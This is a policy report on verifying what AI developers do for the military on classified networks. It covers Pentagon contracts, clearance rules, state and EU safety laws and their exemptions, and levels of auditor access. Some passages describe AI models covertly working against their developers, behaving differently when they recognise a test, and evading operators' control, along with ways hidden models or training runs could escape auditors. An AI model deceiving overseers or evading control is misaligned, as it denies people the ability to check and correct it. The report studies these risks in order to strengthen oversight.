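# Verification and safeguards for AI developers that also do military or classified work

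## What AI developers do for the military, and what has to be verified

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models now sell chatbots and programming tools to the public and also run the same technology, or versions of it, for the United States military on networks that carry state secrets. Outsiders can examine the public products, read the published test results and complain when something looks wrong. They can do very little of this on the military side because much of the work is classified, meaning that only people with a government security clearance and a need to know may see its details.

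AI safety rules, whether a company or a government writes them, are of little use if nobody can check that developers follow them. Verification means gathering evidence that lets someone outside a developer judge whether its claims are true or whether it complies with a rule. Many of those claims concern safeguards, the measures that limit what a model does or how people use it. How much classified work hinders verification depends on what the work is and who is doing the verifying.

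### From prototypes to secret networks

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to its announcement (CDAO, 2025), each contract has a ceiling of $200 million and is for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps instead of answering a single question. Albon (2025) noted at the time, in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

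Documents on AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon became public only after more than a year, and only because journalists sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request US government records. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Under the agreements, the Pentagon could also give the companies test datasets and briefings on its missions and threats, and they would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and where the technology was heading.

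At first, most of this work stayed outside the classified networks. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for sensitive but unclassified tasks, with Google's Gemini as its first model. At the time, Anthropic was the only one of the four contractors with models in classified use, through the software company Palantir. Early in 2026 the Pentagon sought to extend the contracts to its classified networks. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use, and the other three contractors signed.

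The public announcement followed on 1 May 2026 and named seven companies. The Pentagon added Oracle later the same day, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, lists all eight in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: SpaceX (which now includes xAI and its Grok models), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They are to deploy their products on secret and top-secret networks for "lawful operational use".

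A developer can sign an agreement before its models are running on classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish which of the eight already had authorisation to operate on those networks. The wait may have been short. Newer entrants told Reuters that the military had cut the process from 18 months or longer to under three, according to the Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that by September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the move of classified systems from Anthropic to other vendors at about 90% complete. He also said that military users of Palantir's Maven system had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok and liked them.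 Michael has an interest in making the switch sound smooth, so the 90% is best taken as a rough figure. Still, his account is fairly clear public evidence that several developers' models are now used for classified work.

### Impact Levels, clearance and need to know

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by Impact Level, based on how sensitive the data is and how much damage its loss or corruption would do. GenAI.mil runs at Level 5, the highest for unclassified data. Level 6 covers data up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency's security guide, *DoD Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), requires a Level 6 service to run on dedicated, separate infrastructure, though the agency expects that infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial one. In practice, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, this means a closed environment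 that connects only to SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret data. Cleared US citizens operate Microsoft's service from three regions more than 500 miles apart.

Level 7 is less clearly defined, because the DISA guide's definitions stop at Level 6. For anything above Secret, the guide refers buyers to cloud services from the intelligence agencies. DefenseScoop describes Level 7 as the most stringent tier, for top-secret and other highly sensitive information.

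These authorisations concern whether a service keeps data confidential, intact and available. They do not assess whether a model is safe, so a model that helped with every request, however dangerous, could run in a cloud that met the Level 6 requirements in full.

People's access to classified information follows separate rules. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three conditions: an agency has found the person eligible, the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person needs to know the particular information. The finding of eligibility is usually called a clearance, and it rests on a background investigation under Executive Order 12968. The other two conditions limit what verification can achieve. An expert with a top-secret clearance can still be refused access if the government decides she has no need to know. If she is given access, the nondisclosure agreement bars her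 from telling the public what she saw.

A company cannot classify its own work at will. The US executive order on classification applies to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, and it forbids classifying information to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment. But it also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something that the separate facts do not. A developer's logs of which chips ran which jobs might well fall under that clause, and they are among the records that an outside checker would most want.

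### Four kinds of secret work

"Classified AI work" covers activities that overlap with a developer's civilian business to very different degrees. The table compares these activities by four things they may share with the civilian business. The base model is the trained model that a developer adapts into both its public and its government versions. A government model is a version adapted for government users, often with fewer refusals. The network rules and the released contracts support some of the entries, and the rest are inferences from how developers normally build models. The row on secret training is the most speculative.

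| Secret work | Base model | Staff | Chips | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an unchanged commercial model on a classified network | Identical | Cleared engineers install and support it | Separate, inside the closed network | Same or nearly so |
| Adapting a government model | Same starting point, then altered | The developer's engineers, or the government's own if the model is open | Commercial chips until secret data enters, closed ones after that | Mostly shared |
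| Training or research in secret | A commercial model or a new one | Probably drawn from the same small pool of researchers | Either side's | Methods may flow both ways |
| Secret testing of dangerous capabilities | Often the model the public uses | Cleared testers, with the developer's help | Closed, if the test questions are secret | Shared code to run the model, secret questions |

Military use of an unchanged commercial model is the easiest case for an outsider to verify. A trained model is a file, and if the file on the classified network is identical to the commercial one, public tests of the commercial model give some evidence about both. They give less evidence about the whole system, because the military can connect the model to other software and give it different standing instructions. The developer's staff may be present when that happens. The Intercept found a clause in OpenAI's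 amended contract, dated 27 February 2026, under which company engineers work inside the military and can be sent to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations.

Public tests are somewhat less reliable as evidence about a government model, since adapting the model may change exactly the behaviour they measured. ChatGPT Mil, which joined GenAI.mil together with a version of Grok on 31 August 2026, is a mild and unclassified example. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon describes it as a familiar commercial product "tailored to warfighter needs", which are mostly planning, policy and administrative documents. Open models allow more extensive changes. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that the military can inspect and modify Nvidia's Nemotron models to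 suit a defence use. It could presumably do so without telling Nvidia, in which case even an honest developer could not describe the version in service.

There is much less evidence about secret training. All four developers' contracts include "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, and they let the Pentagon supply briefings to inform what the companies develop and release. These terms are equally compatible with secret training runs and with ordinary product feedback. The released documents don't record a training run on a classified network, but the government blacked out the descriptions of the deliverables it added later, so the lack of a record is weak evidence either way.

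Secret capability tests are secret mainly because of their questions and answers, not the model being tested. To find out whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need questions that draw on weapons secrets, and Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information about the development of weapons of mass destruction. Millions of people may use the tested product and never learn the result. The 2025 contracts also include related work, "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict for the Pentagon what their own future models might make possible. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in The Intercept that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest. Her objection is stronger when no outsider can read the forecast.

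### The claims, and who wants them checked

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives a wide list of things that a verifier might try to confirm, from the number of chips in use to whether a system serves a particular sector such as the military. For a developer with classified work, four claims cover most of what people argue about:

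- The model was tested. A checker would want the test records, and proof that the tested version is the one in service.
- Its safeguards are on. This takes access to the running system, or at least to its settings and a sample of what it refuses.
- The customer uses it within the agreed limits. Here the evidence is mostly in the customer's hands. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he answered that he did not know.
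- No undeclared training took place. The evidence would be a record of what the developer's chips were doing, complete enough to leave no room for a hidden run.

The board thinks verifiers can confirm, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, how it divides that power between training and use, and whether it followed a declared testing procedure. It is much less hopeful about verifying the inner workings of models, which even their developers cannot reliably establish.

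Three audiences might want to verify what AI developers do for the military. The legislature and courts in a developer's own country want to know whether the developer and its government customer obey the law. The public wants to know whether the companies keep their promises. Rival states, especially China, want to know whether those who publicly commit to caution are secretly ignoring it in a military programme.

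A dispute from September 2026 concerns whether OpenAI agreed to provide the Pentagon with a model that rarely refuses requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document released through a lawsuit contains a request to OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to it. However, the records request covered only final documents, none of the released files is marked as a draft, and a separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of the contract with the same number. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract. Hours later, after Biddle had approached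 OpenAI, the lawyer told him to disregard the confirmation. A clerical mix-up is entirely possible, but outsiders cannot tell whether one occurred.

A judge could probably determine quickly whether OpenAI's claim is true, because the Freedom of Information Act lets courts read withheld records in private. A congressional committee with cleared members could request the same pages. The public could then rely on the ruling or the committee's statement while the contract stayed redacted. Publishing the contract would satisfy most of the public, but it would do little to reassure an official in Beijing, who has no reason to believe that it is the only contract or that the model behaves as it requires. He would want to test the running model himself or have someone he trusts do it, and the Pentagon would be very unlikely to agree. The UN board notes that it is hard to find an auditor all sides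 trust, and that disclosing even basic facts, such as the location of computing sites, could reveal strategic information.

### Proving that something did not happen

Testing is the only one of the four claims that a developer can support mainly by handing over records, which a checker can examine for faults. The other three are largely claims that something did not happen, namely that nobody switched off the safeguards, used the model outside the limits, or ran an undeclared training job. To verify them, a checker has to look everywhere these things could have happened, and some of those places are closed to the checker. Much could happen there, because the guide expects a Level 6 cloud to be a near copy of the commercial one.

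Partial access is still useful because it can set an upper limit on hidden work. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and outsiders can account for everything that 95,000 of them did last year, while the other 5,000 sit on a classified network. The outsiders cannot rule out secret training, but they can say that any secret run was no larger than 5,000 chips could manage in a year. That might rule out a new frontier model. It would not rule out a government model trained to stop refusing requests, since adapting an existing model takes far less computing power than building one. The limit also holds only if the developer has no more than 100,000 chips, which outsiders would need to verify.

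Someone with a clearance could inspect a developer's classified work and report back, which may be enough for a legislature or a court. But a clearance may not give access to all of that work, because Executive Order 13526 allows special access programs, which restrict information to a small group even among people with the right clearance. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system for the whole government, has a right of access to these programs, but for the most sensitive ones an agency head may limit that access to the office's director alone.

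## Which rules apply to military and classified AI work

Even an inspector with every clearance can check compliance only with the rules that apply to the work being inspected. A rule's coverage is the set of companies, models, uses and sites it applies to, and an exemption is a provision that removes military or national-security activity from that set. The main AI safety laws in the United States and Europe all make some allowance for military work, but they do so in different ways, which affects how much is left to verify.

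A hypothetical developer makes the rules easier to compare. It is based in California, has annual revenue of $2 billion, and trains a base model using 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, which it sells to the public in America and Europe. It adapts the base model into a government model that refuses fewer requests, for use by a defence ministry. It then trains another model from scratch, also with 3 × 10^26 operations, that only people with security clearances will use. For the American laws, the ministry is the Pentagon, and for the European laws, it belongs to an EU member state.

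### Five ways to define coverage

A rule can cover everything a company does. Such a rule would apply to all three models in the example, whatever the developer called them, but not to other organisations that do the same work, such as a contractor that adapts an open model or a government laboratory that trains its own. Legislators usually add a size threshold. California, New York and Illinois put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They count the revenue of affiliates, so a developer could not avoid these duties by moving its defence business into a small subsidiary. An independent start-up that built models only for the military might stay below the threshold for years.

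Rules that apply to a model cover its trained weights wherever they are used, and many of the hazards come from those weights. If the base model can help someone make a pathogen, the government version probably can too, and a thief would gain at least as much by stealing it. But someone has to decide when an adapted model counts as a new one. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version and leaves each developer to explain in its safety framework how it makes that judgement. Training a model to refuse less removes a safeguard, even though it may barely change the model's test scores.

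The EU defines its military exemption by what people use a model for. This lets a legislature regulate civilian uses of AI without regulating military ones. But a base model has no single purpose, and a customer can put it to a new use without modifying the model. The exemption also gives developers a reason to label civilian work as military.

Computing power is easier to measure. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must then test it, reduce its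 risks, report serious incidents and secure it. The three American states set their threshold at 10^26 operations. They count any later fine-tuning by the developer together with the original training, so the government model in the example is above the threshold from the start.

Such thresholds miss smaller models, including some that a military might find useful. Suppose that a classified network has 5,000 chips and that each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, which many developers used in 2023 and 2024. In a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the network could perform roughly 6 × 10^25 operations. A model trained with all of them would be well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below the American one. The same number of newer chips would reach the American threshold sooner. A threshold also helps a verifier only if the verifier can measure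 whether a model crosses it. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and consider whether people other than the developer can tell which models they cover.

The last option is to define coverage by site. Data centers are harder to hide than files, and inspectors can visit them. But a developer can train a model at a listed site and copy it to an unlisted one. New York's law uses location as an extra condition and covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The base model would meet that condition through its customers in New York. The classified-only model might not, unless perhaps an army base there used it, and state officials would have no obvious way to find out whether one did.

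### What the American state laws exclude

None of the three state laws specifically exempts military models. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework that applies to its "frontier models", including those it supplies to the government. The developer must also publish a report when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to a third party. Because the Pentagon is a third party, supplying it with either the government model or the classified-only model seems to trigger this duty. But the act does not count supplying a model as deployment if the Pentagon receives it mainly to evaluate it or help develop it. A developer with a contract for prototypes might try to rely on that exclusion.

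The act instead leaves risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

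A lawful military operation that uses the government model clearly falls within this exclusion. An accident is harder to classify. If the model escapes its operators' control during a lawful exercise, the exercise is a lawful federal activity, but the escape is not an activity anyone carried out in the ordinary sense. The act does not define the phrase or specify who decides whether a secret activity was lawful. A state attorney general might have to contest that lawfulness to bring a case.

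The exclusion for federal activity affects incident reports less. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and such incidents include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. This part of the definition doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is where the exclusion appears. The law would therefore require a developer to report an injury caused by losing control of a model on a classified network, but the nondisclosure agreements its cleared engineers signed could forbid them from telling a state office anything.

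Under section 5(d) of California's act, a duty does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's federal contract. "Strictly" presumably limits this to cases where the developer cannot obey both. Even so, the Pentagon and a developer can reduce what state law requires through the terms of their contract, which the public may never see.

The act's main provision on published documents lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves evidence for a later investigation. However, the act gives no state official a right to read that copy. It also has no provision on whether a developer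 may redact the fact that a model exists, which may be the most sensitive fact about a classified-only model.

The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds, exclusion for federal activity and rule on redactions as California's law. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it applies from 1 January 2027. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The only outright exceptions are for academic research at the state's universities and for the public research consortium Empire AI and its institute. The act has no equivalent of California's contract clause, so a developer whose Pentagon contract conflicts with it would have to argue that federal law overrides state law.

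An earlier version of the act would have given regulators stronger access rights. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, which describes that version, told businesses to expect that regulators could ask for unredacted material. The final text contains no such right, but the new state office that administers the act may make rules on further reporting, including rules on developers sending it their frameworks.

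Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its definitions and thresholds otherwise closely follow those of the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings.

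The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect national security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, take no notes and keep the contents confidential. These precautions suit sensitive commercial material, but they do not give auditors access to classified material, because the act contains nothing about security clearances and Illinois cannot grant them. An auditor without a clearance would probably have to leave classified work out of the audit. The report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so a careful reader might notice the omission unless the developer redacted that passage.

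The state would learn little more than the public does, because the developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency. Another section of the act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, even though the audit provisions never entitle the state to one.

### The EU's "exclusively" and the Council of Europe's Article 3

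Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems to the extent that someone markets, installs or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether that person is a soldier or a contractor, and whether or not anyone has modified the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the source for this wording, reproduces the article as it stood before the amendments of July 2026. Those amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems, added two prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office new enforcement powers, among other changes, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

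Recital 24 explains how "exclusively" applies to dual-use systems. Recitals do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. The recital deals with several cases:

- A provider sells a system for both military and civilian purposes. The system is in scope and the provider must comply.
- A provider sells a system for civilian purposes and an army uses it. The army's use is out of scope. The provider's duties for the civilian product would seem to continue, since the exclusion applies only "in so far" as the purpose is military.
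- Someone takes a military system and uses it, even temporarily, for humanitarian work or policing. That use is in scope, and whoever makes it must ensure that the system complies.

In the last case, the borrower is responsible for compliance. A police force that tried out the defence ministry's government model, for example, would have to bring it into line with the Act. Outsiders are least likely to discover this kind of case, because both the lender and the borrower may treat the arrangement as confidential.

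The military exemption in Article 2(3) covers only "AI systems". The Act treats a model as the trained component and a system as the product built around it, and it has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Two later paragraphs of Article 2, on scientific research and on development before release, refer to "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters evidently could have included models in the military exemption too. On this wording, the exemption does not cover general-purpose models, and the developer in the example keeps all its duties for the base model even while a defence ministry uses it.

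However, Article 2(3) also provides that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, "regardless of the type of entity" to which they entrust the task. A company that builds a model solely for a defence ministry could claim to be such an entity. This argument looks weak for the base model, which the public uses, and fairly strong for the classified-only model. Courts have had little time to settle the question, because the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness.

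The exemption may also be broader than EU law requires. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a Verfassungsblog essay, argues that the exemption contradicts earlier decisions of the EU's Court of Justice and that national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security in practice. In *Privacy International* (2020), the court held that EU law applied when a state ordered telecoms companies to pass data to its security agencies, even though the purpose was national security. By the same reasoning, EU law might still govern a private AI developer's duties when its customer is an army. The Act's wording supports the opposite reading, at least for AI systems.

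The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence. A state also need not apply the convention to its national security activities, on the understanding that they respect international law, including human-rights law, and its own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency's use of the government model would therefore come with a condition that an army's use would not. The convention sets no threshold for computing power and has no separate rules for base models. Its duties fall on states, which choose how to apply them to companies.

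### The three models under each law

| | Base model sold to the public | Government model for a defence ministry | Model only for classified use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework and model report; incident reports within 15 days | Same duties, less redactions, risks from lawful federal activity and anything a federal contract overrides | As for the government model, though redaction might remove most of the report |
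| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same; incident reports within 72 hours | As in California but without the contract clause, and only with a link to New York | The same, if the model has any link to New York |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audit from 2028 | Much the same, plus an annual independent audit | The audit applies on paper; no provision for clearances | The same |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models and for systemic risk | Defence use exempt; duties for the base model continue | System exempt; status of the model unclear |
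| Council of Europe convention | States decide how to bind the developer | Outside the convention | Outside the convention |

The results depend heavily on the customer, and also on who trains the model. If the developer sold its government model to Britain's defence ministry instead of the Pentagon, neither California's exclusion for federal activity nor its contract clause would apply. The developer would then have to give California more information about its work for an ally than about its work for the American military. New York and Illinois apply their laws to a "person", defined as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental body, so neither law would cover a model that a federal laboratory trained for itself.

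The duties in the table also don't necessarily constrain developers in practice. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while each of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts is worth up to $200 million. A developer that had to choose between violating California's law and losing a Pentagon contract would have a financial incentive to violate the law.

### Are the exemptions justified?

Three arguments for the exemptions appear in the laws themselves or in the debate around them, and some are better than others. One is secrecy, since a public report on what a military model can do, or on where its safeguards fail, would interest an adversary. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that the US government may want to keep others uncertain about the most advanced capabilities, at least for a while. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish a report,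 but it doesn't justify excusing the developer from writing one and giving it to someone with a clearance.

The argument about legal powers is harder to answer. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and American states cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. The EU and California therefore had limited room to regulate military and classified work. National legislatures do have that power, so the argument explains the exemptions in these particular laws but not why a defence ministry's developer should have no supervisor at all.

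Recital 24 also cites the "specific nature and operational needs" of national-security work. An urgent deployment, for example, might not be able to wait for a civilian regulator's paperwork. The recital adds that public international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. That reasoning goes back to an early draft by the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council, which ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, quotes in its analysis of the exemption. International law governs how armed forces choose and attack targets, but it places no direct duty on a software company to test whether a base model could help with bioweapons, or to protect the model from theft.

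Opponents of broad exemptions point out that the same base model creates the same hazards for both sets of customers. The government model in the example is arguably more dangerous, since it refuses less. If a foreign intelligence service steals it, or it evades its operators' control, the fact that a defence ministry commissioned it will protect nobody.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a hazard comes mainly from how a model is used or from the model itself. Hitting the wrong target in an airstrike is mainly a hazard of use, and there is a reasonable case for leaving it to military law and military courts. Theft, loss of control and dangerous knowledge come mainly from the model. Exempting military and classified work from rules on these hazards is hard to defend except where a legislature lacks the power to regulate it, and secrecy should affect only who receives information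 about them.

### Between exemption and full coverage

If that distinction is right, an obvious compromise is to have the developer test, document and secure the base model under the ordinary rules, and to exempt only the defence ministry's use of it. As worded, the EU AI Act already does roughly this for general-purpose models. Outsiders would not need to see anything classified, and the ministry would start from a better-tested model.

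The rule has two weaknesses. Adapting a model can make earlier tests unreliable, so the rule would need to state which changes require new tests. It also doesn't cover a model that has no public version. The classified-only model in the example shares methods and staff with the commercial business, but it is a separate file with its own hazards.

The alternative is to apply the same duties to all three models and have a cleared body supervise the secret ones. The developer would write the same framework, run the same tests and report the same incidents, but for classified work it would file the results with officials with the necessary clearances. Parts of this idea have already been proposed. CSET suggests that a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could receive sensitive information about frontier models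 and pass it to the agencies that need it. CSET also warns that too much government secrecy would cause mistrust and misunderstanding abroad.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) arrives at a similar mechanism by criticizing a law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. OpenAI wants Congress to turn the state laws into a national one and stop the states from regulating the same risks. Khan points out that the developer would write the safety report and decide what to remove from it, under headings broad enough to cover almost anything. The annual audit would not correct this, because it would test whether the developer had followed its own framework, not whether the redactions were fair. She suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator and that someone have the authority to settle disputes over redactions. Her suggestion applies to frontier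 models in general, but it is most needed when developers redact information for national security.

The state laws could accommodate such a body. California may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. The federal rule need not require any disclosure to California, so a cleared federal office could receive the reports on classified models without conflicting with state law. New York allows the same substitution but requires copies of the reports, which would recreate the conflict over classified information. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

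Building the cleared body would be slow. Khan notes that evaluating frontier models with classified intelligence needs clearances, arrangements between agencies and ways of sharing data that do not yet exist in usable form. She also warns Congress against blocking the state laws before the federal replacement works, which would leave a period with neither in force. Delay matters less for classified models than for public ones because the states can learn little about classified models anyway.

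Independence is the more serious difficulty. CAISI and the Pentagon both belong to the executive branch, and a president who wanted a model in service quickly could pressure both. A supervisor that also reported to Congress would be harder to pressure. It could also keep its findings classified but publish summary figures, such as how many models it had reviewed and how many had failed to meet a duty. From January 2027, California's emergency office must similarly produce an annual report of anonymised and aggregated incidents, leaving out anything that would harm national security.

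A cleared supervisor would still need to know which models exist. A developer could report accurately and fully on its base model and its government model but never mention a third model. The supervisor would depend on the developer or the Pentagon to disclose that model unless it could check the developer's computing records itself.

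## How outside assessors gain access to a developer with secrets

An outside assessor is an independent person or organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its practices. Assessors mostly see what the developer chooses to show them. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so for now American developers mostly admit assessors under contracts that the developers help write.

The developer and the assessor usually start by agreeing which claim the assessor will check, and then which models, systems and dates she will examine. The developer grants access, the assessor runs tests, the developer reviews the draft report for confidential material, and the assessor publishes it. Companies have ways of protecting trade secrets at each step. Classified material is harder to handle because the developer has no right to share it. A developer can immediately show an unreleased product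 to an assessor it trusts, but it cannot show her a classified system until the government has given her a security clearance and agreed that she needs the information.

### Agreeing the claim and the scope

"Our models are safe" is too vague for anyone to check. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, agreed on narrower claims with OpenAI in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes all four. They concern "subversion", which is when a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

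- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, someone could detect the reasoning.

The wording of a claim can exclude classified work without mentioning it. Apollo's third claim concerns internal use, so it doesn't cover what a model does for the Pentagon. A developer invites questions about its government models if it claims to test "every model we supply," but not if it claims to test "our public models."

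The same problem arises when the two sides agree on the audit's scope. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that accurate findings about the system examined can still give a wrong picture of the company. One cause is "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. Their examples include versions for government agencies, which may have different guardrails, and custom weights that the developer has moved to a data centre under a customer's control. A government model on a classified network can fit both descriptions.

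An assessor can reduce this risk by asking for a list of every version in service, including those she will not test. If the existence of a model is classified, the developer cannot put it on the list, and the assessor may not learn that the list is incomplete. She could ask the developer to state in writing whether secrecy rules have limited its answer, though the developer might need the government's permission to tell her even that.

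### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an assessor sends requests to a model and reads its answers, much as a customer does, but often with higher usage limits and access to unreleased versions. Grey-box access also lets the assessor see some of the model's inner workings, such as some of its internal calculations or samples of its training records. White-box access gives the assessor full access to the model, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training.

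Black-box tests work well for questions such as whether a model will write working attack code. They are weaker evidence about deception, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found such differences, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testing for this kind of behaviour now requires looking inside the model. The technical point is sound, although Apollo sells such evaluations and so gains from deeper access.

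Access to a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no safety guardrails, is especially useful when assessors cannot test a government model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors test this version to find out how much harm a model could do if its guardrails failed. A government model with few refusals probably resembles the helpful-only version more than it resembles the public product. An assessor without a clearance could therefore estimate the worst that the government model might do by testing a helpful-only version of its base model. The estimate would miss any skills that the government model gained from secret training data and any harm that depends on the military software connected to it. It also would not show which safeguards the Pentagon has left on.

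White-box access to the government model would be much harder to arrange. Models sometimes reproduce their training data, so if the military adapted a model using secret documents, it would probably treat the new weights as secret too.

### Four levels of assurance

The depth of an assessor's access limits how much confidence their conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that confidence explicit. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

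| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What the assessor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of how the company allocates computing power; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
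| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams; short-notice inspections; physical checks of chips | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon. Some of them work for Apollo, METR and Transluce, which OpenAI has since engaged as assessors. They are therefore partly arguing for their own services when they call for more auditing, though they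 are frank about how little AAL-1 can establish.

At AAL-3, every company activity is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it, and auditors can see all the information about it. A developer that keeps its government models closed to assessors therefore cannot meet AAL-3 for the company as a whole, however open it is about its public products. It could still reach AAL-2 for its commercial work. AAL-4, which the paper compares to verifying an arms-control treaty, may require government participation and auditors with security clearances.

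### From "employee-like access" to sixteen November

Until autumn 2026, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that add evidence to claims about their capabilities and safeguards. This definition barely covers a developer's staff or internal records.

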